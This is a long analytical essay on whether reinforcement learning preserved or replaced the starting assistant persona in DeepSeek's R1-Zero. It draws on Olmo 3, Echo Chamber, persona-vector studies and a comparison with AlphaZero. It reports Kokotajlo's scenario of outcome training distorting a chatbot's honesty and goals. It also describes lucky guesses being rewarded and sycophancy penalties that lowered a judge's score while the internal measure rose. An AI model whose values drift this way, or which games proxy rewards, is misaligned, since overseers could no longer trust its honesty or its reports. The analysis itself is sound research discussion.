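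The instruction data totals 6.1 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the roughly 6 trillion in the whole corpus, and it comes late in training. That is still more than the 3.4 billion tokens (counting repeats) that Ai2 used in the SFT stage for its non-reasoning 7-billion-parameter chat model.

Ettinger and colleagues took the reasoning data from several other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini. Because some of it came from DeepSeek's models, the corpus for this "zero" model probably contained reasoning in a style that goes back through R1 to R1-Zero.

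Ai2 also tried to remove names by deleting text in which a prompt or response identified the model that wrote it. Ettinger and colleagues remark that getting a model to identify itself correctly takes real work when so much of its data comes from other models. A base model trained on the filtered data could learn how an AI assistant answers without learning what the assistant is called, which is another reason not to rely on the name a model gives itself.

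Ai2 also removed the labels. In a small trial, it left the special markers of a chat template in the Tülu 3 data. The model then wrote those markers in its answers, and its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 49% to 0%, mainly because the grading program could no longer read the answers. When ordinary words replaced the markers, the model scored 46%. Ai2 dropped the template and separated the messages with blank lines. In this part of the corpus, a helpful response follows a request without a named author.

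For reinforcement learning, Ai2 used a prompt without a user or an assistant. The mathematics version contains instructions to solve the problem step by step and put the answer on its own line after the word "Answer:". Ettinger and colleagues found that simple prompts like this worked much better than templates with think tags, because midtraining had excluded most special formatting. Lambert's "few instructions" therefore don't make every template work, since this base model had seen billions of tokens of instructions and still did poorly with a format it hadn't seen.

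DeepSeek put an assistant in R1-Zero's prompt template but says that it added no assistant data to the base model's training corpus. Ai2 did nearly the reverse with Olmo 3 RL-Zero, including assistant data in the corpus but leaving the assistant out of the prompt.

The corpus clearly affected what reinforcement learning could do. Ettinger and colleagues compared two early versions of the base model, one of which had too little reasoning data in midtraining. That version's responses didn't get longer during reinforcement learning, and it didn't learn to backtrack or check its answers. So the familiar self-questioning voice depended on the model having been trained on similar text. DeepSeek says R1-Zero's base model was trained on plenty of worked reasoning, but doesn't say how much of it sounded like R1-Zero.

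Ettinger and colleagues measured accuracy and length but not character. But Ai2 has published checkpoints (saved copies) of the model from before and after midtraining, so anyone could prompt both with R1-Zero's template and questions about the model itself. If only the later checkpoint answered as an assistant, the data added in midtraining would be the likely reason.

### A base model from before ChatGPT

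The Olmo comparison would test the effect of instruction data, but even the earlier checkpoint had been trained on recent web text. Someone would have to repeat the run on a base model from before ChatGPT to find out whether R1-Zero's method works without any chatbot text in the corpus.

LLaMA 1 is an obvious candidate, because almost all of its data predates ChatGPT and the rest, such as books and code, is unlikely to contain a chatbot's refusals. The 7-billion-parameter version would fail at AIME problems, leaving GRPO with no correct answers to reinforce, but easier questions would solve this. If the model answers grade-school problems correctly 5% of the time, a group of 16 attempts at one problem will include at least one correct answer about 56% of the time, which is enough to learn from.

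If LLaMA 1 didn't improve, it would be hard to tell whether it had no assistant to draw on or was just bad at mathematics. Kissane and colleagues had the same problem with its refusals. A cleaner test would train two new base models of the same size, one on web crawls that stop in October 2022 and one on an equal amount of text that includes later crawls. Common Crawl's snapshots are dated, so the data for this exists. Both models would then undergo reinforcement learning with R1-Zero's template, the same questions and the same reward.

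If the older-data model failed to follow the template while the other succeeded, Lambert's conjecture would look right, though the older data might be missing chatbot text in general rather than instruction data specifically. If both learned equally well, human writing would be enough to get the method started. It would then be worth asking the two trained models who they are and how they would handle a harmful request. If they solved the same problems but only the newer-data model answered like a chatbot, that would mean recent web text had taught it to act like a chatbot but was not the source of its problem-solving ability.

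Nobody seems to have published such a test. The models in the zero RL studies by Liu, Zeng and their colleagues all came out in 2023 or later, so their developers could have collected chatbot text, intentionally or not.

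## Whether reinforcement learning keeps or replaces the starting character

A third view is that even if R1-Zero started as some kind of assistant, this hardly matters, because long training on outcomes turns the starting character into something that resembles nobody in the pretraining corpus. The template and the chatbot text would then explain only the model's responses early in training.

The clearest statement of this view comes from a comment on the post in which Marks and colleagues set out the persona selection model. The commenter is almost certainly Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, because a reader of *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* mentions "Daniel Kokotajlo's comment" together with that post. In the scenario, a company first trains a model to be a helpful, harmless and honest chatbot, then trains it extensively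 to complete difficult tasks. The second kind of training distorts the chatbot's character rather than replacing it. The model still values honesty, for example, but no longer counts a convenient turn of phrase as dishonest. Gathering information starts as a way of being helpful and becomes a goal in itself.

Another participant compared this to the forelimbs of mammals, which share an ancestor but look very different from it and from one another, and Kokotajlo agreed. On this view, whatever exists at the last step descends continuously from the assistant at the first, but calling it "the Assistant" becomes more and more misleading as training continues.

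R1-Zero might seem especially exposed to this. The company in the scenario had trained the chatbot's identity into the model before the long training began, whereas DeepSeek established R1-Zero's character with only a short prompt. DeepSeek then sampled about 5.3 million responses and rewarded them only for their answers and tags. It would have welcomed some of the change, since *DeepSeek-R1* argues that copying human thought keeps models from exploring "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways".

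*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* adds that if training only chose between characters who write like people, the model's reasoning should stay readable, but with enough reinforcement learning it can become harder to read. R1-Zero's mixture of Chinese and English is a mild case at most, because bilingual people mix languages too. The post leaves open where weak training, which might only select a persona, becomes strong training.

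Kokotajlo is concerned about reinforcement learning that uses more computation than pretraining, and R1-Zero's run was much smaller. Even if every response had reached the maximum length, the model would have generated about 211 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the 14.8 trillion in its pretraining corpus. Token counts are a crude measure, since a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour a lot, but R1-Zero is still a weak test of what happens when reinforcement learning exceeds pretraining.

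Supporters of the persona selection model don't claim to have ruled this out. In *persona selection model*, a shorter account of the theory, Anthropic is confident that the theory describes an important part of how today's assistants behave, but less sure how complete the explanation is and whether post-training also gives models goals of their own, separate from those of any character they play. The forum essay *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* goes further and calls persona theory an incomplete model of AI behaviour, both now and in future.

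### How loosely the run held the model to its start

GRPO's penalty for departing from a reference policy is usually meant to keep training stable, and *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), which uses GRPO, describes it that way. The penalty might seem to protect the starting character, but that is not its usual purpose.

The penalty in R1-Zero's run was also very weak, with $\beta$ at only 0.001. Suppose training has made every token in a 5,000-token response 2% more likely than it was under the reference policy. The whole response is then about $e^{99}$ times as likely, but DeepSeek's formula gives a penalty of only about 0.1. By comparison, each correct answer had an advantage of +1.73 in the earlier example with 4 correct answers out of 16. A model could therefore move a long way from its reference if doing so helped it get answers right.

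DeepSeek replaced the reference model every 400 steps, so DeepSeek-V3-Base filled that role for less than 4% of the 10,400-step run.

GRPO also clips each update to limit how much the model changes. DeepSeek doesn't give the clip setting for R1-Zero. For R1's first round of reinforcement learning, which used the same learning rate and $\beta$ as R1-Zero, it set $\epsilon$ to 10, so a good response could become 11 times as likely before the clip took effect. DeepSeek says a lower value would cut off the learning signal from many tokens, while a higher one could make training unstable.

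All of this fits the third view, since almost nothing in the run's settings would have stopped the model from losing its starting character. But something must also cause the change, and the mathematics of the penalty has a surprising implication for traits that the reward ignores.

### Why traits the reward ignores should survive

Let $x$ be the prompt, including the template, and $y$ a response with reward $r(x,y)$. Leaving out GRPO's refinements, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

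$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

which is the average reward minus the penalty. The best possible policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, substitute it into the first expression, which then becomes

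$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

So the ideal result of training is the reference policy with each response scaled up according to its reward. Suppose the base model answers a question correctly 15.6% of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. If $\beta$ were 1, each correct answer would count $e$ times as much, or about 2.7 times, and the success rate would rise to only 33%. With R1-Zero's $\beta$ of 0.001, each correct answer counts $e^{1000}$ times as much, a number with 435 digits, so the ideal policy is, for practical purposes, the base model with its wrong answers removed.

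Now compare two responses to the same question:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the odds between the two responses don't change. A base model that writes a correct, courteous proof three times as often as a correct, curt one would still do so after training. Oh and colleagues say that the reweighting depends only on the answer, not on the reasoning or its style.

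The weak anchor doesn't change this result, because $\beta$ cancels when two responses have equal rewards. Replacing the reference after each round doesn't change it either. If each of $k$ rounds reached its own ideal policy, the final policy would be proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_0$ is the base model. Two equally rewarded responses would therefore keep the relative odds they had under $\pi_0$.

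In theory, then, a character can survive a very long run with almost no protection if its traits don't affect whether its answers are right. This is nearly the opposite of what the third view predicts. It also narrows the question, since a trait could disappear either because it affects accuracy or because real training falls short of the ideal.

### Two voices compete for the same reward

Traits often affect accuracy, even when no reward program scores them. Suppose the base model answers in one of two voices. It sounds like a patient tutor in 70% of its responses, and 20% of those are correct. It sounds like a hasty forum poster in the other 30%, and 10% of those are correct.

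Keeping only the correct answers leaves 17% of the original responses, with 14% from the tutor (0.7 × 0.2) and 3% from the poster (0.3 × 0.1). The tutor's share of the remaining answers is now 14/17, or about 82%. Filtering for correctness again would not change that share, because every remaining answer is correct.

The result changes if training can alter how often the model uses each voice but can't make either voice more accurate. The tutor then always has an advantage of 0.1 in its success rate. In a simple model of training, the log-odds of the two voices (the logarithm of one share divided by the other) grow by that difference in each unit of time:

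$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$$

where $p$ is the tutor's share. The log-odds start at $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ and must reach $\ln 99 \approx 4.60$ for the tutor to have 99% of the responses. That takes about 37.5 units of time, and the poster's share keeps shrinking afterwards. A modest difference in accuracy is enough to nearly eliminate a voice that began with almost a third of the responses.

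Both voices would probably improve during a real run, shrinking the gap between them. If the gap starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 10% in each unit of time, the total change in log-odds is only 1, and the tutor levels off at about 86%. How common the losing voice remains therefore depends on whether it gets better at solving the problems before training makes it rare.

If the two voices are equally accurate, training doesn't change their odds on average, as in the earlier example of polite answers, but the odds can still shift by chance. Suppose half of the model's responses are polite and a group contains four correct answers. All four will be polite about one time in 16, and training on that group will make the model slightly more polite. Other groups will make it less polite, and DeepSeek averaged over 32 questions at each step, so most of these shifts cancel out. The remaining shifts can add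 up over thousands of steps, much as a gene with no effect on survival can spread through a population or vanish from it.

A strong penalty tied to DeepSeek-V3-Base would have pulled such accidental changes back. R1-Zero had a weaker anchor, and its reference policy absorbed the changes within 400 steps, which made them part of the new baseline.

A neural network also uses the same parameters to produce every response, so it can't adjust each one separately, as the ideal formula assumes it can. Reinforcing a correct solution therefore makes its vocabulary, its layout and perhaps its attitude to the reader more likely in other responses. How much these side effects matter is an empirical question.

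### Models that settled on one format

The most useful experiment so far comes from Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, who pretrained their own models so that they knew exactly what was in the corpus. The models had 150 million or 1 billion parameters. Most of the corpora contained general mathematical text and a mixture of three sets of problems with solutions:

- TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems with short computer programs as solutions, which GPT-3.5 wrote.
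- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million problems, also with solutions in code, but in a recognisably different format.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million problems with solutions in ordinary language.

Zhao and colleagues joined each question to its solution without a chat template. They then applied reinforcement learning directly (zero RL), using grade-school problems from GSM8K and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Each dataset had its own layout and tags, so they could tell which one a response resembled.

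The models initially wrote in a mixture of formats. During reinforcement learning, nearly all responses converged on one format, usually within the first pass through the questions. Accuracy also rose most during this period. Much of the early improvement seems to have come from switching to one format, as in the two-voice example, rather than from solving problems better within a format.

The formats' starting shares didn't determine which one became dominant. In one run with a 150-million-parameter model, 28% of the responses were in TinyGSM's format at the start and 62% were in OpenMathInstruct1's, but TinyGSM's became dominant. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the corpus and repeated the experiment. The starting shares were similar and TinyGSM's format was still more accurate, but OpenMathInstruct1's became dominant. The model ended up less accurate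 than in the first run and got worse towards the end, which Zhao and colleagues call a failure of the training.

A billion-parameter model pretrained on all three sets settled on ordinary language, even though that format was the least common at the start and less accurate than TinyGSM's. The simple calculation with fixed success rates would have predicted the wrong format. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more capacity to answer correctly in ordinary language. If so, the outcome depended on how accurate the format could become with training.

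R1-Zero's base model is hundreds of times larger still, so its most common voice at the first step may be a poor guide to the voice that training would reinforce. If most of its early responses read like textbook prose, for example, a survey of them could still miss a rarer character with more room to improve.

The strength of the penalty, $\beta$, also mattered. Zhao and colleagues trained the same 150-million-parameter model with $\beta$ at 0.001, as in R1-Zero's run, and at 0.01. With the higher value, the model still gave some answers in ordinary language, and its accuracy on single attempts was about the same. The higher value also prevented a late drop in the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

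Another method, expert iteration, preserved even more variety. It samples 64 solutions to each problem, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes the original base model on them, then repeats the process. The model shifted only mildly towards one format, though it also improved less. Zhao and colleagues think this is because every round starts again from the original base model. DeepSeek's moving reference instead carried each round's changes into the next.

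The result hardest to reconcile with the theory that neutral traits survive is a change in punctuation. Zhao and colleagues pretrained a small model on TinyGSM alone, so it had only one format to choose from. At first, it used a mixture of single and double quotation marks around the descriptions in its programs. During reinforcement learning, it settled on one kind, although the programs would run equally well with either and the reward didn't directly favor one. That kind may have been more common in solutions the model had learned well, or the change may have been a side effect of training.

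These results concern solution formats in small models, not personas. A response can't be both a bare program and an essay, but the same assistant could write either. Language models wrote the solutions in all three sets, so if an assistant's character was present throughout, switching formats wouldn't have removed it. Most of the experiments used Proximal Policy Optimization, the older method with a second network. GRPO produced the same trend but was less stable, and accuracy often collapsed briefly before recovering.

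Still, *Echo Chamber* weakens both simpler accounts of R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning didn't preserve the models' starting mixture, so a character present at the first step could easily have disappeared. But the format that replaced the mixture came from the pretraining corpus, so even if the character was replaced, the model may still have resembled something in its data.

### Rare moves and measured traits

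Training can also bring out behaviour that was almost absent, as an experiment with chess shows. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games. They fine-tuned the models on examples of reasoning, then trained them with GRPO on chess puzzles. A model received a reward only if every move in its solution was right.

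On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it could bring out correct moves the model had hardly ever made, though it also strengthened some wrong ones. Whether the training appears to select existing behavior or discover new behavior can therefore depend on how hard the problem is.

R1-Zero rarely used "wait" early in the run and often used it late, which could be a similar case. A voice that stops and doubts itself may have been rare in the corpus but effective on hard competition problems. RL would then have selected an existing voice rather than created a new one. But Shen and colleagues' models reasoned in chess moves without any words and had been through SFT, so their results can't show what happens to a character in zero RL.

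No published study seems to have measured persona traits before and after zero RL. The closest evidence comes from models that already had some assistant training, and it is mixed.

Oh and colleagues studied how well models adopt personas when prompted. Models trained with rewards for checkable answers tended to be more robust to persona prompts on checkable tasks. But one such model was less convincing as a kindergartener than a model without this training. Playing a young child convincingly can require getting mathematics wrong, which training on correct answers would discourage. This suggests that outcome reward can weaken a model's ability to play other characters, which would make its default voice harder to change.

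Artur Carneiro, a Stanford student, measured a single trait more directly in *Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?*, a *CS 224R Final Report*. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user who is wrong. Carneiro used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished chat model, and gave it multiple-choice science questions in which the user always claimed to believe the wrong answer. One version of the training rewarded only correct answers. He then measured the trait in two ways:

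1. GPT-4.1-mini read each response and scored how far it deferred to the user's belief, from 0 to 100.
2. A persona vector measured the trait inside the model. Carneiro found it much as Kissane and colleagues found the refusal direction, by comparing activations under instructions to please the user with activations under instructions to be honest.

After 200 steps of GRPO with the correctness reward, the deference score had fallen by about 3 points and the internal measure had barely changed. This looks like evidence that traits persist. It is slightly stronger than it seems, because agreeing with the user always produced the wrong answer in this task, so the reward discouraged sycophancy.

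The experiment was much gentler than R1-Zero's run, however. It lasted 200 steps rather than 10,400, its $\beta$ of 0.04 was forty times as high, and Carneiro trained only a small set of added parameters. The model's manners also came from earlier post-training, whereas R1-Zero's could come only from its corpus and its prompt. The experiment therefore might not show whether a trait would survive a run like R1-Zero's.

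### Following a character through one run

Researchers would need to measure R1-Zero's persona at many points in training to find out whether it kept its starting character. Comparing DeepSeek-V3-Base with the finished model would be a good start, but any difference could have several causes. An early change that coincided with a jump in accuracy would suggest selection, while a slow change that continued after accuracy levelled off would look more like drift.

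*Echo Chamber* followed formats through training in this way, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) does something similar for traits in pretraining. It calculates persona vectors for traits such as humour, impoliteness and sycophancy at successive checkpoints of two open models, Olmo 3 and Apertus. In Apertus, the vectors for different traits were already distinct at the earliest checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens of a 15-trillion-token corpus, but they kept changing before they settled near the end of pretraining. Researchers could continue the same calculation through a zero RL run that starts where pretraining stops.

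The Assistant Axis that Lu and colleagues found could provide a broader measure of whether the model was becoming more or less like an assistant. According to Anthropic's *assistant axis*, it captures more of the variation between personas than any other direction. Researchers could compute the axis from DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek's chat model, because it comes from the same base model as R1-Zero. They could then measure each checkpoint's position on the axis, using questions about the model itself and everyday problems as well as mathematics.

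The third view needs a different test, because a model that had become something new might still have a position on the axis. Researchers could map the directions in which DeepSeek-V3-Base's activations vary across many human and fictional roles, then check what share of each later checkpoint's activity those directions explain. If the share stayed high while the model's position moved, training would have selected another familiar character. A steady fall would fit Kokotajlo's view better, particularly if readers could also no longer match the model's answers to any kind of person. A fall on mathematics questions alone could just mean that the model had found an unusual way to solve them.

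Carneiro's other runs show why researchers should use internal measures alongside judgements of the text. In both runs where he added a penalty based on the judge's deference score, that score fell but the persona vector showed more sycophancy. When he then penalised the internal measure as well, it collapsed, but the judge's score didn't change significantly. Researchers should therefore keep persona measures out of the reward and use more than one of them.

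R1-Zero's training run would be the best one to study. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with a copy of the current model, which makes about 25 copies between the base model and the finished one. If DeepSeek kept them, it could trace the character through the whole run without training anything new.

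## How far the comparison with AlphaZero holds

R1-Zero was trained from a base model, though the "Zero" in its name suggests that it started from nothing. DeepMind, Google's AI company, had used the same word for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, game-playing programs that began by moving at random and went on to beat the leading programs of their day. If R1-Zero had also started from nothing, there would have been no character for its training to keep or replace.

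*DeepSeek-R1* doesn't mention AlphaGo or AlphaZero where it introduces R1-Zero and explains the training. It calls the model's improvement "self-evolution", which sounds like AlphaZero's self-play, but R1-Zero had no opponent. The original version of the preprint named the two programs only as the inspiration for an experiment with tree search, which DeepSeek listed among its unsuccessful attempts. The broader comparison between R1-Zero's training and AlphaZero's seems to come mostly from readers.

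### The human data behind each program

AlphaGo, which DeepMind described in 2016, first learned the board game Go from human games. DeepMind trained its policy network, which proposes moves, on about 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's next move. DeepMind then improved this network by reinforcement learning and trained a second network on self-play games to predict the winner.

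Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed human games from the training in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started with random weights and took only the stones on the board as input. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and called this version AlphaZero. *Science* published the final account in 2018 as *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

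| Program | Human games in training | Hand-designed input features | Start of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015–16 versions) | Yes | Yes | Network that imitates people |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Yes | Network that imitates people |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | No | Random network |
| AlphaZero | No | No | Random network |

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning algorithm but began with human games, so this match is some evidence that starting from human games gave no long-run advantage.

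A more controlled test supports the same conclusion. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture to imitate human experts. This network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught player did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training.

### How self-play produces training data

AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position $s$ and produces two outputs. One is a set of probabilities $p$ for the possible moves, and the other is an estimate $v$ of who will win. Training repeats a cycle:

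1. Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 ways in which the game might continue. This is Monte Carlo tree search. It favours moves that the network rates as likely, moves that have led to good positions, and moves that it hasn't yet explored much.
2. The program converts the number of visits to each move into new probabilities, $\pi$, which usually favour much stronger moves than the network's own.
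3. The program chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then give the result $z$, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. The network trains on positions from recent games.

The fourth step adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The second penalises a gap between the network's move probabilities and those from the search, and the third keeps the parameters small.

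If the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search visits it in 960 of its 1,600 simulations, the new target for that move is 60%. Training pushes the network towards that target, so the next search starts from a better guess.

R1-Zero's training had no search step. GRPO gives one advantage to a whole response, which may be thousands of tokens long, whereas AlphaGo Zero's search gives its network a target for every move. Both programs depend on outcomes, but AlphaGo Zero gets far more detailed guidance from each one.

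The three-day run produced 4.9 million games and the 40-day run 29 million. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million responses, so its training was close in size to the shorter run by number of attempts. The main difference is that R1-Zero started from a pretrained model, while both of those runs started from random weights.

### What "tabula rasa" meant

*Tabula rasa* is Latin for "blank slate". In the *Science* paper, Silver and colleagues use it to mean learning "without domain-specific human knowledge or data". DeepMind (2017) also used the phrase when it announced AlphaGo Zero, and described AlphaGo as the program's teacher. The teacher was weak at first. DeepMind's *AlphaZero shedding new light on chess shogi and Go* explains that the untrained network initially plays completely at random.

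In the AlphaZero preprint, Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they gave the program. They supplied the complete rules, arranged its inputs in a grid to match the board, and used the typical number of legal moves to set how much it experimented.

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this is already too much for a blank slate. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, writes cognition as

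$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

where $a$ stands for built-in algorithms, $r$ for built-in ways of representing things, $k$ for built-in knowledge and $e$ for experience. A true blank slate would have no $r$ or $k$ and hardly any $a$.

By this standard, the Go programs had a lot built in. DeepMind's programmers supplied the tree search and chose convolutional layers, which recognise a pattern wherever it appears on the board. In AlphaGo Zero, they also used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change a position's value. Marcus compares this with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which had neither rules nor tree search. He suspects that DeepMind tried that system on Go without success, but he offers no direct evidence.

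A defender of DeepMind can reply that the rules and the search are not human example data. The rules determine which moves are legal and the search looks ahead, but neither records a good player's choices. Marcus grants in a footnote that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero needed no libraries of human games.

AlphaZero also did without one of the built-in advantages, the use of the Go board's symmetries, and still won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero in the *Science* paper's match. It kept the rules, the convolutional layers and the search, so Marcus's main examples still apply. His argument shows that the programs weren't literally blank slates, but it is consistent with the narrower claim that they learned without human games.

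R1-Zero fails even that narrower test. DeepSeek-V3-Base had learned from its corpus before reinforcement learning began, so everything it had learned counts as part of Marcus's $k$ for that stage. Marcus makes a similar point about evolution, which he regards as a way of building prior knowledge into animals, not as an alternative to it.

### What the methods share

R1-Zero still resembles AlphaZero in that DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to imitate during reinforcement learning, just as DeepMind gave AlphaZero no games to imitate. Both systems were rewarded for results, though R1-Zero was also rewarded for format.

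The companies also gave similar reasons for avoiding human examples. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues warn that expert data may limit a system's performance. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that a model that copies human reasoning can't become better than its examples. DeepMind had better evidence for this, because it also trained a network to imitate human players for comparison. DeepSeek's R1, which did learn from examples, scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on the AIME.

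Both methods produced strategies that nobody had scripted. AlphaGo Zero discovered several joseki, the standard sequences of moves that human players use in the corners, and later preferred variations that professionals hadn't known. It learned ladders only late in training, although people usually learn this type of capture early. Over training, R1-Zero came to check its work and try alternatives far more often, although its template had no instruction to do either.

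But "nobody scripted it" is a weaker claim for R1-Zero than for AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero had never seen a human game, so it must have found the human joseki it played by itself. R1-Zero could have been repeating its pretraining data when it wrote that it should reconsider a step, and Liu and colleagues found such phrases in its base model's responses before any reinforcement learning.

### Random play ends in a result, but random text doesn't

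The largest difference is the initial policy. AlphaGo Zero began with random weights, while R1-Zero began with a model that had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of mostly human text. This pretraining was necessary, because without it the model would have produced almost no correct answers for reinforcement learning to reward.

Silver and colleagues ended every game of AlphaGo Zero's training within 722 moves and scored the final position, so one side always won, even when both played randomly. Every position therefore had a winner and a loser to learn from, starting with the first game. A win is less certain in chess and shogi, because AlphaZero's training counted overlong games as draws, but random play can still produce some wins.

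Self-play matters here as much as the rules do. If AlphaGo Zero had played only against a champion from the start, it would have lost almost every game, and the results would have given it little evidence about which moves were better. Against a copy of itself, it could win about half the time, however badly both sides played.

Now consider a language model with random weights. It gives each token roughly the same probability, and DeepSeek-V3's technical report puts the vocabulary at about 128,000 tokens. The chance of writing one particular string of ten tokens is

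$$\left(\frac{1}{128{,}000}\right)^{10} \approx 8.5 \times 10^{-52}$$

or about $10^{-51}$. It barely helps to let the string appear anywhere in a response. If every response in R1-Zero's run had reached the maximum length, there would have been about 211 billion places for the string to begin, and the expected number of appearances would still be only about $2 \times 10^{-40}$.

A random model would write the token that ends a response about once in 128,000 tokens, so roughly 77% of its responses would hit the initial limit of 32,768 tokens before finishing.

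With 16 wrong answers in every group, all the advantages would be zero. The penalty for departing from the reference policy wouldn't change the model either, because the model and its reference are identical at the start. After 10,400 steps, the model would still be writing random tokens. It wouldn't earn the format reward either if each tag took several tokens to write. If each tag were a single token, the model might produce the tags in the right order by chance and learn the layout, but not any mathematics.

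Ten tokens is an arbitrary length, and very short answers would change the calculation. If a correct response were one particular token, 5.3 million attempts would include about 42 successes. Training could then reinforce those successes, but the model would probably learn which answers were common before it learned how to work any of them out. With two tokens, the expected number of successes falls to about 0.0003.

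DeepSeek-V3-Base already solved 15.6% of the AIME problems it attempted, so R1-Zero had correct answers to learn from at the start of training. The base model learned to solve these problems from the same corpus from which it learned about tutors, forum posters and chatbots. A developer could try to separate the mathematical ability from the knowledge of these roles by pretraining a model on equations and proofs alone, but DeepSeek did not do this.

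### Where the problems came from

AlphaGo Zero generated its own positions by playing. R1-Zero couldn't set its own problems, so DeepSeek had to supply them, and Guo and colleagues describe where they came from:

- The mathematics questions came from exams and from competitions that ranged from regional contests to international Olympiads.
- The coding questions resembled those on competitive programming websites. Another 8,000 problems asked the model to fix bugs that people had reported in real software projects.
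- The science questions offered between four and eight possible answers. Nearly half were about chemistry.
- Some logic problems were brain-teasers from the web. Software generated others, including ciphers and number puzzles.

The main categories add up to about 80,000 questions, but this may not be the exact set R1-Zero was trained on. Training took 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or 332,800 in total, which DeepSeek says was 1.6 passes through the data. The full set would therefore contain about 208,000 different questions.

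Either way, R1-Zero had a fixed supply of questions, and their difficulty didn't rise as the model improved. AlphaGo Zero's opponent improved whenever it did, so the games never became too easy. If R1-Zero solves a question on 95% of its attempts, all 16 answers in a group will be correct about 44% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from that group's accuracy rewards. To keep improving, it would need harder questions from its developers.

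Broad pretraining also had an advantage, because a single R1-Zero could work on algebra, chemistry and code, whereas DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero's approach a form of general tabula rasa learning "limited to three games", and notes that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

### Who decides what counts as success

The rules of a board game define winning, so a program that applies them correctly can't be wrong about who won. DeepMind did have to choose a scoring system for AlphaGo Zero's training, but once it had, every result was exact. It chose one called Tromp-Taylor because the usual human systems can't always score a game that stops before the players have settled their borders.

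DeepSeek wanted good reasoning, but its reference answers and software tests are only proxies for it. A reference answer can be wrong, and a program can pass its tests but fail on other inputs. A model can also guess on multiple-choice questions. With four options, random guessing will get about 4 of 16 answers right, and each lucky answer will have an advantage of about +1.73, the same as if it had come from sound reasoning.

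A player can also win a game by luck despite a terrible move. But AlphaGo Zero's search compares that move with the alternatives, so AlphaGo Zero can learn to avoid it even after a win. R1-Zero had no equivalent check on its individual steps.

People and their software therefore had more influence on what counted as success for R1-Zero than for AlphaZero. They chose problems with a short answer that someone would want, though they did not reward a persona directly.

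### Moves, words and the players who use them

Moves in Go and chess have no meaning outside their game. A Go player has at most 362 choices, the 361 points on the board and a pass. Silver and colleagues represented chess with 4,672 possible moves and set the probability of illegal ones to zero.

People use "sorry" to apologise and "wait" to interrupt themselves, and a model that learns to predict these words also learns who tends to say them and when. R1-Zero could improve its reasoning only by writing more of this language, so rewarding a useful phrase could also bring in other traits of the people who normally use it. Rewarding AlphaZero for placing a stone on a board can't have this effect.

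Observers see character in how these programs play. The AlphaGo Zero paper compares a game from the third hour of training to a human beginner's, because the program was greedily capturing stones. The program had no beginners' games to copy, so the resemblance must come from the game itself, in which capturing stones is an obvious first idea. If R1-Zero sounds like a patient tutor, there are at least two possible explanations: patience may help with hard problems, and the pretraining corpus contained a lot of text by tutors.

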